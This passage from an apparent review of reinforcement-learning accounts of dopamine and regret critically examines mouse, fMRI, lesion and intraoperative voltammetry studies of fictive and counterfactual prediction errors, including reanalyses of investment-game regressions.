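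Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman went further in 2023, arguing that dopamine in the pathway to the ventral striatum need not be an error signal. They filmed the faces and bodies of untrained mice as they learned that a sound came before a reward. The strength of a mouse's first dopamine responses to the reward was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how its dopamine response to the sound developed. A model that learned a policy directly, with dopamine setting its learning rate, could also explain the effects of stimulating dopamine at natural strengths, while learning from values could not.

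A learning rate, unlike an error, sets only the size of a change and not its direction, so another signal would have to determine whether an action becomes more or less likely. If Coddington and colleagues are right, dopamine can train actions without any Q-values. Their account is hard to reconcile with the finding that dopamine release in the rats described earlier was no greater when they were learning faster. Those rats, unlike the mice, were already trained, so dopamine may have a different role at the start of learning.

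### Silencing dopamine while mice choose

In *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning*, Fleps, Yang and colleagues (2025) suppressed dopamine neurons on one side of the brain while mice chose between the arms of a T-shaped maze. The mice first learned that food was in the left arm. The experimenters then moved the food to the right arm, on the side opposite the implant. After the move, they suppressed the neurons for five seconds as the mouse began each turn, and for another five seconds after each correct turn.

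The mice were slower to switch. After finding food on the right, they were less likely than control mice to go right again, as expected if dopamine at the time of reward strengthens the choice that led to it. This deficit appeared only in the first session after the food moved, so the mice could finish learning with this pathway silenced on one side, perhaps by using the other side of the brain or another system.

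The experiment links dopamine to later choices, but the silencing lasted through both the turn and the reward, so we can't tell which signal mattered. The maze also offered a single choice followed by food, like a bandit task, so a weakened prediction error would slow the growth of a Q-value, a SARSA value or an actor's preference alike.

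## Brain imaging of people who see what they missed

Experimenters can show human volunteers what a rejected option would have paid more easily than they can show mice. But researchers can rarely record from human neurons or measure human dopamine, so most of what they know about the human response to missed rewards comes from functional MRI. This technique records the BOLD signal, which depends on blood oxygen and is a slow, indirect measure of neural activity.

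### From a learning model to a brain image

A learning model gives one prediction error per trial, while a scanner records an image of the whole brain about every two seconds. To connect them, a researcher first fits the model to a person's choices, which yields a learning rate. The researcher runs the fitted model through that person's trials and records the prediction error on each. Each error becomes a spike at the moment the outcome appeared, with a height equal to the size of the error. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researcher replaces each spike with a standard curve that peaks about five seconds later and then falls, and adds up the overlapping curves. The sum predicts the BOLD signal in any brain area whose activity follows the model's errors. Researchers call this method model-based fMRI.

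The scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, or voxels, each about 3 millimetres across. For each voxel, a regression fits the recorded signal with a weighted sum of the forecast and other predictors, such as button presses and head movements. A group analysis then tests whether the forecast's average weight across people differs from zero. If 40,000 voxels had nothing to do with the task, about 40 would still pass a threshold of P < 0.001 by chance. Some studies correct for the number of tests, while others use a more lenient rule that only requires a few neighbouring voxels to pass together.

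A prediction error is easy to confuse with the reward it contains. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner's estimate varies from trial to trial, independently of the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the reward and the prediction error is then 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.93, so a voxel that follows the reward alone would look very much like one that follows the error. A better test enters the reward and the expectation as separate predictors. If the voxel follows the error, its activity should rise with the reward and fall with the expectation.

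Even this test can miss a real error signal. A high expectation should raise activity when the options appear and lower it when the outcome appears. If these two moments are only a second or two apart, the slow BOLD signal blurs them together and the effects partly cancel.

### The investment game

The game in *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* gives each player $100 and shows them part of the price history of a real stock market. The player uses a slider to choose what share of the portfolio to invest, from none to all. Three-quarters of a second after the player confirms the bet, the next stretch of prices appears, with the percentage change and the portfolio's new value. Each market lasts 20 decisions. The prices are historical, so the player's bets cannot affect them.

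The fictive error over gains is f⁺ = (1 − b) r⁺, where r⁺ is the market's rise and b is the fraction invested. A player who invests 30% before a 10% rise gains 3% of the portfolio and misses another 7 percentage points. After a fall, the best choice would have been to invest nothing, so the fictive error is the same size as the player's loss. Researchers then can't separate a response to the missed outcome from a response to the real one, which is a good reason to concentrate on gains.

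The researchers also calculated a prediction error without using a learning model. They treated the bet as a measure of how much the player expected to gain and subtracted it from the actual gain, after putting both on a common scale. They call the result a TD error, although it contains no estimate of future value.

In the original study of 54 people, fictive errors strongly predicted how players changed their bets, and the BOLD signal tracked these errors in areas that receive dopamine. According to Boorman and colleagues, these areas were the dorsal striatum and part of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the head.

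Chiu and colleagues then asked whether addiction changes how people respond to missed gains. They scanned 31 heavy smokers, who typically smoked about 19 cigarettes a day. Each smoker played on two days, once after smoking as much as they wanted and once about 11 hours after their last cigarette. The comparison group was 31 non-smokers from the earlier study. Activity in the caudate nucleus rose with the fictive error in the non-smokers, and in the smokers on both days. Chiu and colleagues had first removed from the fictive error everything it shared with their prediction error, so the caudate was not responding only to prediction error.

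Fictive errors guided the next bets of non-smokers but apparently not those of smokers, whether or not the smokers had just smoked. Prediction errors did influence smokers' bets, and more strongly on the day they had smoked. Chiu and colleagues concluded that smokers' brains compute what they might have gained but don't use it to guide their choices. They saw a parallel with addiction itself, since addicted people often know that their habit harms them and continue anyway.

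All the groups earned about the same. The study can't show whether smoking changed how people bet, since people who bet this way may be more likely to take up smoking. The claim that smokers ignored the signal has a more basic problem, because it depends on how the researchers analysed the bets.

### Did the smokers ignore what they missed?

The analysis predicts a player's next bet from the previous bet and the last market movement. After a rise, the part that matters here is

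c₁ r⁺ + c₂ g

where g is the player's actual gain, b r⁺, and c₁ and c₂ are the weights that fit the bets best. Since the fictive error is the market rise minus the actual gain, a player who follows it should have a positive c₁ and a negative c₂. Non-smokers had both. In smokers, the market rise still predicted the next bet, but c₂ was not significantly different from zero. This is the evidence that they ignored the fictive error.

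But the market rise is also the sum of the points the player gained and the points the player missed. The same expression can therefore take another form:

c₁ r⁺ + c₂ g = c₁ f⁺ + (c₁ + c₂) g

c₁ is the weight on each point missed, and c₁ + c₂ is the weight on each point gained. If c₂ is zero, the two weights are equal. So the smokers' next bets apparently rose about as much for a point they had missed as for a point they had gained, which would mean they were not ignoring missed gains. A player who invests more after the market goes up, whatever they had at stake, would behave this way. So would a learner who used complete feedback to estimate how well the market was doing.

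The negative c₂ in non-smokers shows something narrower than it first seems to: they gave missed points *more* weight than points they had gained.

Gu and colleagues published the weights for 63 healthy adults who played a similar game, so we can calculate the size of the effect. In ordinary play, c₁ was 4.93 and c₂ was −2.96, with bets measured in standard deviations of each player's own bets. After a 10% rise, someone who had bet 30%, and so missed 7 points, would raise the next bet by 0.40 standard deviations. Someone who had bet 90%, and so missed 1 point, would raise it by 0.23. If only the fictive error mattered, the first player's increase would be seven times as large as the second's, but it is less than twice as large.

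The limit on bets is unlikely to be the main reason c₂ is negative. A player who has already invested 90% can add at most 10 points, so large bets leave little room for an increase. But Gu's players also tended to raise their bets after the market fell, and those increases were no smaller for people who had bet a lot. Another possibility is that players with a large gain wanted to protect some of it. The regression cannot distinguish this from regret, because at any given market rise a player who gained more also missed less.

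### Changing how players think about a loss

The same arithmetic affects Gu's main finding that reappraisal weakens the influence of fictive errors. In half the markets, players followed instructions to think like professional traders, for whom one gain or loss matters little. In the other half, they treated every decision as important. The table gives the published weights in both forms.

| | Market rise (c₁) | Actual gain (c₂) | Weight per point missed | Weight per point gained |
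|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 4.93 | −2.96 | 4.93 | 1.97 |
| Thinking like a trader | 4.23 | −0.69 | 4.23 | 3.54 |

The change in c₂ was statistically significant when Gu and colleagues pooled all the bets (P = 0.007) and just short of significance when they compared individual players' weights (P = 0.06). They took the change to mean that missed gains had lost influence, but the weight per point missed fell only slightly, and not significantly (P = 0.09), while the weight per point gained nearly doubled. Thinking like a trader may therefore have made players respond more to what they won, rather than less to what they missed.

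The scans give some support to the original interpretation. When players thought like traders, the response to fictive errors shrank in the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex that many researchers link to feelings and the state of the body. Activity there was also less closely coupled with activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other unpleasant emotions. We would expect both changes if the players felt less regret. However, the response in the striatum did not change significantly, and the whole-brain comparisons used a lenient threshold (P < 0.005 in at least ten neighbouring voxels).

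People also varied widely. Gu and colleagues set aside three players whose bets tended to fall after the market rose. Of the other 60, 31 had a negative c₂ and 29 had a positive one, so almost half gave more weight to points gained than to points missed. The players with a negative c₂ showed stronger responses to fictive errors in the insula and orbitofrontal cortex. Gu and colleagues divided the players this way only after seeing the data, and they advise caution about the division. Because the split was so even, many players probably had a true c₂ near zero and fell into one group or the other by chance.

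### Regret in the orbitofrontal cortex

The investment studies infer regret from a formula, while other researchers set out to study the emotion directly. Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, scanned people as they chose between two gambles. On some trials they learned only the result of the gamble they had chosen, so they could be disappointed but could not compare that result with the other gamble's. On other trials they also saw the result of the gamble they had rejected.

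Outcomes that gave more cause for regret were accompanied by more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (the part nearest the midline), the anterior cingulate cortex just behind it, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Over the experiment, people increasingly avoided choices they might regret, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala grew with this tendency. The same pattern of activity also appeared just before a choice. Coricelli and colleagues suggest that one circuit supports both the experience and the anticipation of regret.

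This claim matters because it would explain how regret after one outcome could influence the next choice. But the overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem. A voxel contains a great many neurons, and different ones could be active before and after the choice. Orbitofrontal activity also reflects how much people value an outcome, so a strong response to a large missed payoff might represent the value of that payoff rather than the pain of missing it.

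To isolate regret, *Decision-related loss* compared it with disappointment over losses of the same size. People disliked the outcome more after regret and had a stronger desire to switch. Both emotions activated the anterior insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but regret activated them more. The insula also appeared in Gu's comparison.

Neither study tested a learning rule. People could learn to avoid regret by lowering the value they assign to one option, by learning about both options, or by deciding in advance to be more careful. A map of where regret occurs in the brain does not show which of these they do.

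### A signal for values or for preferences?

*Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (2011) tested learning rules. People repeatedly chose between two options and then saw the outcomes of both. The two options' probabilities of reward varied independently. This design could separate errors that update action values from a signal that trains a preference for one action over the other.

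In the earlier example, a learner expects 3 from the chosen option, receives 2 and sees that the other option would have given 8. The prediction error is 2 − 3 = −1. A signal that trains preferences can instead be the difference between the two rewards, 2 − 8 = −6. If the learner had expected 7, the prediction error would have been −5, but the difference between the rewards would still have been −6.

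Activity in the striatum matched a direct comparison of the two rewards, rising with the reward people received and falling with the reward they missed. It did not depend on what they had expected. Their choices were also consistent with a learner that adjusts preferences. This is evidence against Q-learning in the striatum, since every form of Q-learning subtracts an expectation.

The result supports a learner that compares the reward it got with the one it missed and needs no critic. It is not straightforward evidence for an actor-critic, because the error that trains the actor includes the critic's expectation and so should also have varied with what people expected. The relative-value learner described by Klein and colleagues doesn't fit well either, because it subtracts the advantage it expected. All these conclusions rely on the absence of an effect of expectation, but the BOLD signal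 could have hidden such an effect if the options and the outcome came close together in time.

A later study, *Reward and fictive prediction error signals in ventral striatum* (2021), reached a different result. People also learned from uncertain money rewards, and Q-learning described both their choices and their brain activity better than an actor-critic did. The researchers then let the brain data influence the model's settings for each person. This improved the fit of the actor-critic models and revealed errors in the values of actions and also in the value of the situation, which the most common analysis had missed. If changing the fitting method can uncover a signal, failing to find one in another experiment is weak evidence that it does not exist.

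The 2021 study also found that activity in the left ventral striatum tracked reward prediction errors, while activity in the right tracked fictive errors. This division is surprising, and the two sides would need to be compared directly in other tasks before anyone based a theory on it.

### Adding missed outcomes to Q-learning

*Neural systems for choice and valuation with counterfactual learning signals* (2014) comes closer to testing the full algorithm, because it used an investment task in which one decision affected the next. Eighty men played 80 rounds of three decisions each, and had to accept losses along the way to reach a state that paid well. A learner that considers only the next reward would do badly, because the value of the next state also matters in this task, which it doesn't in a bandit task.

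The researchers added separate errors for missed gains and missed losses to a standard Q-learning model. The extended model explained the men's choices significantly better. Its estimates of expected value also matched activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while the standard model's estimates did not match activity anywhere. The researchers fitted the model to choices, not scans, so adding parameters did not guarantee a match with brain activity.

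Before the task, the men had followed diets that lacked the raw material for serotonin in one group and for dopamine in the other. The groups differed in how the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the caudate and the dopamine-producing part of the midbrain responded to expected value, but only when the researchers calculated that value with the extended model. Both chemicals thus seem to affect how the brain represents value in this task, but that does not mean that either carries the fictive error. A shortage could change the response by altering attention or motivation, or by weakening another input to the same areas.

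The comparison also doesn't show whether people use Q-learning in particular. Including missed outcomes improves a Q-learning model, but it might improve SARSA just as much.

### Prediction errors for the options people did not take

Boorman and colleagues looked for the counterfactual prediction error, which, unlike the fictive error, depends on what people expected from the unchosen option. They scanned 19 people who were learning how often pictures of a face, a house and a body paid off.

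Each picture also had a point value that changed at random from trial to trial. This design separates learning from regret. Suppose someone thinks the unchosen picture has a 70% chance of paying off, and it does. The counterfactual prediction error is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 whether the picture was worth 10 points or 90, but missing 90 points is far more regrettable.

On two-thirds of trials, people got a second choice between the two pictures they had just turned down. When they saw the result of this second choice, activity in three areas followed the counterfactual prediction error: the lateral frontopolar cortex (at the front of the brain), the dorsomedial frontal cortex, and the posteromedial cortex (near the midline toward the back). This activity was higher if the unchosen picture paid off and lower if people had thought this likely. It did not vary with the difference in points between the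 two pictures, so it did not resemble regret. Activity in the ventral striatum followed ordinary prediction errors for the rewards people received.

The evidence is strongest for the posteromedial cortex, where the *t*-value was 4.35, compared with 2.8 in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and 2.01 in the frontopolar cortex. With 19 people, a *t*-value has to exceed 2.10 to be significant in the usual two-sided test at P < 0.05, so the frontopolar result is significant only in a one-sided test. The posteromedial signal was also stronger in people whose choices showed more learning from unchosen options, with a correlation of 0.64.

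The evidence is stronger that frontopolar cortex plays a related role. While people made their first choice, its activity rose with the chance that the best unchosen picture would be rewarded, and fell as the chances for the other two pictures rose. People who showed this pattern more clearly picked the better picture more often in their second choice. The area seems to keep track of the best alternative, which would help someone switch to it quickly. However, the task encouraged this, because people knew they would usually have to choose again from the pictures they had not chosen.

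Boorman's result suggests that people have separate signals for learning about the options they choose and the ones they don't. It doesn't mean that the cortex runs Q-learning, because the errors came from a statistical model that fitted the choices much better than a delta rule.

### When a missed reward raises striatal activity, and when it lowers it

Missed gains raised caudate activity in the investment game, but missed rewards lowered striatal activity in the 2011 two-option task. Other studies have found both increases and decreases.

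In *A Role for the Striatum in Regret-related Choice Repetition*, Nicolle, Bach and colleagues (2011) let people bet 10p or 50p on whether a card would be blue. A 50p loss and a 10p win both gave cause for regret, because the other bet would have been 40p better. A 50p win and a 10p loss gave cause for relief. Activity in the ventral striatum was lower after regret than after relief when people had chosen the bet themselves, but not when a computer had chosen it. This seems to show that the response depends on responsibility, as a response to regret should.

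The payoffs could also explain this pattern. On average, people won 20p from the two outcomes that gave relief and lost 20p from the two that gave regret. If the striatum responds more strongly to money when people have made the choice that earned it, the same pattern would appear without regret.

Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In their task, 38 people chose how many times to pump a balloon. More pumps earned more points, but a balloon that passed a hidden limit burst and earned nothing. After learning whether they had kept the points, people could choose to see the limit, although this sometimes meant waiting several seconds and the limit changed at random each time. They chose to see it on 52% of the trials they had won. Activity in the caudate and the nucleus accumbens was greater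 when the limit showed that they had missed more.

One possible explanation for the conflict is how researchers calculate and report the signal. If a region's activity rises with the obtained reward minus the missed one, it shows a negative effect when the predictor is the missed reward minus the obtained one. Chiu's group listed the regions whose activity rose with the fictive error, so the list doesn't show where activity fell. But these differences can't explain the whole conflict, because the studies disagree about the direction of the effect even when their results are expressed in the same terms.

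A more specific problem with the investment game is that, at a steady bet, the gain and the missed gain grow together. With a bet of 30%, a 10% market rise brings a gain of 3 points and a miss of 7, while a 20% rise brings a gain of 6 and a miss of 14. A brain region that responds to market rises could therefore appear to track missed gains. Removing the overlap with the prediction error, as Chiu and colleagues did, solves only part of this problem. If the caudate response did partly reflect the market rise, the result in smokers would also be less puzzling, since the market rise influenced their bets as well.

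Timing is a less promising explanation. A missed reward could have a different effect when shown with the real one, because the brain's responses to the two would overlap. But activity rose both in the investment game, which showed everything at once, and in the balloon task, which revealed the limit some seconds after people knew what they had won.

It may matter more whether the missed reward favors doing more of the same action or switching to another. In the investment game, a missed gain means the player should have invested more, and in the balloon task, it means more pumping would have earned more. In the two-option task, a large missed reward is a reason to choose the other option. If the striatum trains the action just taken, a missed reward should raise its signal in the first two tasks and lower it in the third.

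| Study | Striatal activity as more is missed | What the missed reward recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Rises | Invest more |
| Lau and colleagues | Rises | Pump more |
| *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* | Falls | Choose the other option |
| Nicolle and colleagues | Falls, in the ventral part | Bet more after a win, less after a loss |

This account fits the first three rows and would make them all evidence for a signal that trains a policy. The last row is a problem because, under this account, the effects of wins and losses should roughly cancel out. That study is not decisive, since it had scans from only 17 people and the response to money could explain its result. A better test would scan one group of people in one session, keep the missed and obtained rewards unrelated, and vary only whether a missed reward is a reason to continue or to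 switch.

### What pooling the studies can settle

*The road not taken* (Varma, Chowdhury and Yu, 2023) is a meta-analysis of fMRI studies of regret and relief. The right ventral striatum was more active in both. The medial orbitofrontal cortex was more involved in regret, which agrees with Coricelli's result, and the middle part of the cingulate cortex was more involved in relief.

If the striatum carried a signal that rises with the obtained reward and falls with the missed one, relief should raise activity and regret should lower it. An increase in both looks more like a response to any outcome that differs from the alternative, whether better or worse. But the method could also produce this result from studies that disagree. It tests whether the peak coordinates reported by each study cluster more than expected by chance. Studies in which regret raised activity supply coordinates for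 regret, and studies in which relief raised it above regret supply coordinates for relief. If both sets lie in the ventral striatum, the pooled result shows an increase for each emotion, even if no single study found both.

*I could have done otherwise*, a preprint that pools 20 fMRI studies, separates missed outcomes that people saw during a decision task from alternatives they deliberately imagined. The striatum was involved when people evaluated real unchosen outcomes, while imagining a different past relied more on an upper part of the frontal cortex. Across all the studies, the orbitofrontal cortex was a hub for processing alternatives. This is evidence that the striatal response is tied to decision-making and not to every thought about what might have been. It does not show whether that response should increase or decrease.

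### From the signal to the next choice

A teaching signal should change what people do next, but the striatal signal in the balloon task apparently did not. After seeing a larger missed gain, people pumped more on the next trial, by about a tenth of a pump for every pump they had missed, even though the limits were random and there was nothing to learn. Their striatal activity also tracked the missed gain, but neither that activity nor how bad they said they felt predicted how much they changed their pumping.

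Lau and colleagues suggest that missed opportunities may link the activity in the striatum to the change in behaviour. Their data are equally consistent with a missed opportunity affecting the striatum and the next decision separately. The change in behaviour was so small that a weak link could also have gone undetected. *Ventral striatal signal changes represent missed opportunities and predict future choice*, an earlier study with a similar design, did report a link. In that study, people could stop at any point and then saw the most they could have won. The two studies therefore disagree on whether the striatal signal predicts the next choice, which is the question that matters most for learning.

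Nicolle and colleagues found a relation between brain activity and the next bet that most theories of regret do not predict. Early in the task, people tended to repeat bets they had cause to regret, especially after losing 50p, as gamblers do when they chase losses. The dorsal striatum was more active when they went on to repeat such a bet than when they avoided it. Standard learning rules would make a losing bet less attractive. These people may have been trying to make up for the loss, which requires a goal as well as a learned value for the bet.

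In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, players of the investment game learned their own result and then saw how much a partner had invested. The partner's bet did not affect what they earned, but the difference between what they had gained and what that bet would have gained influenced their next bet. Activity in the striatum also tracked this difference. Neither effect appeared when the partner was a computer that invested at random. The missed gain was calculated the same way in both cases, so people must have treated it differently depending on who had made the bet. They may have envied a human partner, or assumed that a human had reasons for a bet that a random computer did not.

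## Patients: damage to the frontal cortex, and dopamine measured during surgery

Brain imaging shows which areas are active when people feel regret, but not whether people need those areas to feel it. Studying people who have lost one of those areas to injury is a stronger test. Imaging also can't identify the chemical behind a signal. Researchers need a probe inside the brain to do that, and they can place one in people only when surgeons are already operating there.

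### Regret after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) gave a gambling task to 18 healthy people and 5 patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. On each trial the player saw two wheels, each with two sectors marked with a win or loss of 50 or 200 French francs. The larger the sector, the more likely that outcome was. The player picked a wheel, and a spinning arrow determined the result. In some blocks only the chosen wheel had an arrow, while in others both did, so the player also saw what the rejected wheel would have paid. Players then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy), while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

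Healthy people who lost 50 were very unhappy if the wheel they had rejected won 200, but roughly neutral if it lost 200. Even winning 50 felt unpleasant if the rejected wheel won 200. The amount they had missed on their own wheel mattered less, so regret affected them more than disappointment did.

The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the result of the wheel they had rejected changed neither their ratings nor their skin conductance. The experimenter checked on each trial that they had registered the results, so they had not simply missed it. The patients also used the full rating scale after wins and losses of 200. Three other patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did report regret.

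Camille and colleagues concluded that the brain produces regret and disappointment by different processes. The patients' ratings are better evidence that they felt no regret than that they still felt disappointment, because the amount they had missed on their own wheel had no significant effect on their ratings after a loss (P = 0.09) or a win (P = 0.14).

Camille and colleagues also tested only five patients. With so few, the signed-rank test they used cannot give a two-sided P below 0.06, but they report P < 0.001 for the difference between the patients' ratings of wins and losses. They must have counted several ratings from each patient as separate observations, which makes it harder to know whether other patients would respond the same way.

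### Did regret guide the choices?

Camille and colleagues also tested whether players tried to avoid regret when choosing. Their regression predicted each choice from the wheels' expected values and from the disappointment and regret each wheel might bring. For regret, it compared the most a player could miss out on by choosing each wheel.

Suppose wheel A has a 20% chance of winning 200 and an 80% chance of losing 50, while wheel B has an 80% chance of winning 50 and a 20% chance of losing 200. Both are worth zero on average. The largest possible regret is 100 for a player who picks A (losing 50 while B wins 50) and 400 for a player who picks B (losing 200 while A wins 200), so the regret term favours A by 300. With the weights from the regression, healthy people would choose A 92% of the time and the patients 65%. The two groups gave expected value about the same weight, but only the healthy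 people gave regret a weight significantly above zero.

However, a player could produce this result without any regret. Unless one wheel is certain to beat the other, the regret term is the sum of the two amounts on A minus the sum of the two amounts on B, whatever their probabilities. Here it is (200 − 50) − (50 − 200) = 300. The term therefore measures how much better A would look to someone who ignored the odds, and a player who treated every probability as closer to 50% than it is would seem to be avoiding regret. The healthy people's weights match those of someone who treats an 80% chance as about 69%, and the patients' weights match those of someone who treats it as about 76%.

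The earnings are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had arranged the results so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often than the other one. Healthy people finished 367 francs ahead on average, while the patients, who followed the odds on the screen more closely, finished 110 francs behind.

Healthy people earned more when they saw both wheels' results (297 francs) than when they saw only the result of the wheel they chose (69 francs). Camille and colleagues attribute this to avoiding regret, but people may also have learned from the rejected wheels that the odds were misleading. In that case, the patients could have done worse because they didn't learn from the rejected wheels' results, and such learning doesn't require emotion. The regression had no term for earlier results, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

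The scoping review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* found only four studies of how brain lesions affect thoughts about what might have been. In line with Camille's result, it reports that people with orbitofrontal injuries showed less emotional arousal in situations that cause regret and did not adjust their gambling to avoid it.

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, suggests a milder deficit. Patients with prefrontal damage volunteered fewer thoughts about how a bad event could have gone differently, but did as well as healthy people when an interviewer asked them specific questions. They may be able to make the comparison but fail to start it. Camille's patients saw the rejected wheel's result on the screen, so they did not have to imagine it, but they still had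 to compare it with their own result unprompted.

Regret may also depend on brain areas outside the orbitofrontal cortex. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* reports a deficit after damage to the cerebellum, an area at the back of the brain known mainly for coordinating movement. Camille's comparison with three other frontal patients could not have revealed this. The evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to regret is stronger, because electrical stimulation through the scalp above it also altered regret in *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making*.

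### Recording dopamine in an awake patient

Surgeons treat some movement disorders by implanting an electrode that stimulates structures deep in the brain. They first map the planned route with fine probes, and this route often crosses the striatum. Some patients have agreed to let researchers add a carbon fibre at this stage and to play a game while awake, which makes the operation up to half an hour longer.

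The researchers measure dopamine by fast-scan cyclic voltammetry. Ten times a second, they sweep the fibre's voltage from −0.6 to +1.4 volts and back, which takes a hundredth of a second. Dopamine molecules at the surface of the fibre give up electrons as the voltage rises and regain them as it falls. This produces a small current whose shape over the sweep depends on which chemicals are present and in what amounts.

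Serotonin, another chemical messenger, produces a similar current, and changes in acidity also affect the measurement. The researchers therefore dip similar fibres into solutions with known amounts of dopamine, fit a regression that predicts the concentration from about a thousand points on each sweep, and apply it to the patient's recording. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, acknowledge that no calibration can match the brain exactly, because even a single fibre changes during a recording. To reduce the error, they combine data from several fibres whose currents resemble those recorded in the patient.

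### When a win lowers dopamine

Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016) used this method in 17 patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons (*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*). The patients played the investment game from the imaging studies, usually for six markets. The fibre was in the caudate or the putamen, neighbouring parts of the dorsal striatum. The researchers calculated the prediction error by comparing each gain or loss with the player's earlier results in the same market.

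Dopamine did not differ reliably between positive and negative prediction errors overall, but it did when the researchers accounted for the size of the bet. Lohrenz and colleagues compared these results with BOLD signals from the 54 healthy people in the original imaging study. The table compares responses to outcomes that were better than expected with responses to those that were worse.

| Share of portfolio invested | Dopamine after better results | BOLD signal after better results |
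|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | Lower | Higher |
| 60–80% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 90–100% | Higher | No reliable difference |

The differences in dopamine appeared between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the outcome. With large bets the signal behaved like a prediction error, but with small bets it changed in the opposite direction.

Kishida and colleagues concluded that dopamine combines the prediction error with a term for how much better or worse the outcome could have been. Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, give a formula for this term, r(1 − b), where r is the change in the market and b is the fraction invested. If E is the gain the player expected, the combined signal is

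D = (b r − E) − r (1 − b)

Kishida and colleagues call the last term a counterfactual prediction error, but it doesn't include an expectation about the unchosen option. After a market rise, it equals the fictive error. After a fall, it is negative, and its size is the extra loss the player would have had by investing everything.

If the market moves by 10% and the player expected no gain or loss, the signal is as follows, in percentage points of the portfolio.

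| Bet | Market | Prediction error | Further gain or loss from investing everything | Combined signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10% | +2 | +8 | −6 |
| 20% | −10% | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| 90% | +10% | +9 | +1 | +8 |
| 90% | −10% | −9 | −1 | −8 |

A player who bets 20% and wins should have a drop in dopamine, because the missed gain is larger than the real one. A loss on the same bet should raise dopamine, because most of the portfolio was not exposed to the fall. The recordings fit this pattern only roughly. In the formula, the prediction error and the missed part cancel at a bet of 50%, but in the patients they seemed to cancel somewhere between 60% and 80%. For them to cancel at 70%, the missed part would need about 2.3 times the weight of the prediction error.

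### What the combined signal could teach

When E is zero, the formula simplifies to 2(b r − r/2), which is twice the difference between the player's result and the result of investing half. This signal would be useful for training a policy. In a rising market, a 20% bet earns money, so an ordinary prediction error could strengthen the habit of betting 20%. The combined signal would weaken that habit, since a larger bet would have earned more. If dopamine trains people in this way, standard Q-learning leaves out part of the teaching signal.

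Montague, Kishida and colleagues point out that the formula amounts to adding a second signal that falls whenever the market rises. On this simpler interpretation, the signal need not involve regret. As in the imaging studies, researchers can't use the game to tell a response to missed gains from a response to market rises.

It is also unclear whether the signal led the players to learn anything. Moran, Kishida and colleagues (2018), in *The Protective Action Encoding of Serotonin Transients in the Human Brain*, note that the game did not require learning.

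The comparison with BOLD also complicates the imaging evidence. In the investment game, missed gains raised activity in the caudate, but the combined signal implies that they lower dopamine. If both findings are right, the caudate activity was not a direct measure of dopamine. Lohrenz and colleagues cite an experiment in rats in which stimulating dopamine neurons produced a BOLD response in the striatum, which was weaker when the frontal cortex was stimulated too. But they compared BOLD in healthy players aged 19 to 54 with dopamine in Parkinson's patients aged 42 to 76, although the two groups bet in similar ways.

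### Disease, treatment or normal dopamine?

Montague, Kishida and colleagues consider three possible sources for the combined signal. Ordinary dopamine neurons may produce it in everyone, and earlier animal experiments may not have detected it because they did not vary missed gains and losses in this way. An unknown class of dopamine neurons may respond to missed outcomes. Or serotonin neurons may carry the part of the signal that reflects missed outcomes and release dopamine they have taken up.

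The last explanation would make the finding much less general. Montague, Kishida and colleagues cite evidence that serotonin neurons release dopamine during treatment with levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, so the combined signal could be partly an effect of the treatment. Moran and colleagues analysed recordings for serotonin from patients most of whom were also in Kishida's study. These patients were off their dopamine medication during surgery, but earlier treatment could still have had lasting effects.

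Moran and colleagues re-estimated dopamine from Kishida's 17 recordings, using a regression trained to separate it from serotonin. The dopamine response still depended on the size of the bet. This makes it less likely that the original result came from mistaking serotonin for dopamine, but the reanalysis checks the method and does not replicate the result in new patients.

In 16 recordings from 14 patients, serotonin showed roughly the opposite pattern to dopamine. After a large serotonin response, players who had bet a lot tended to bet less next time, and players who had bet little tended to bet more. The statistical support for this was modest (P = 0.04), and the correlation does not show that serotonin caused the change.

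A further weakness is how the researchers selected and pooled the outcomes. In Lohrenz's version of the analysis, the reversal at small bets comes from the 440 outcomes left after the researchers excluded large prediction errors, and small bets on which the prediction error and the market had opposite signs. The analysis by bet size used about half of the 2,009 outcomes. It also pooled them across patients, so a few patients with strong responses could have greatly influenced the result.

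### Dopamine in a task with separate gains and losses

In *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (2023), Sands, Jiang and colleagues measured dopamine in the caudate of three patients with essential tremor, a disorder that researchers think leaves the dopamine system intact. The patients learned by trial and error which options to choose. At first every option paid either $1 or nothing. Later, some trials offered options that cost either $1 or nothing, and in the last phase the amounts changed.

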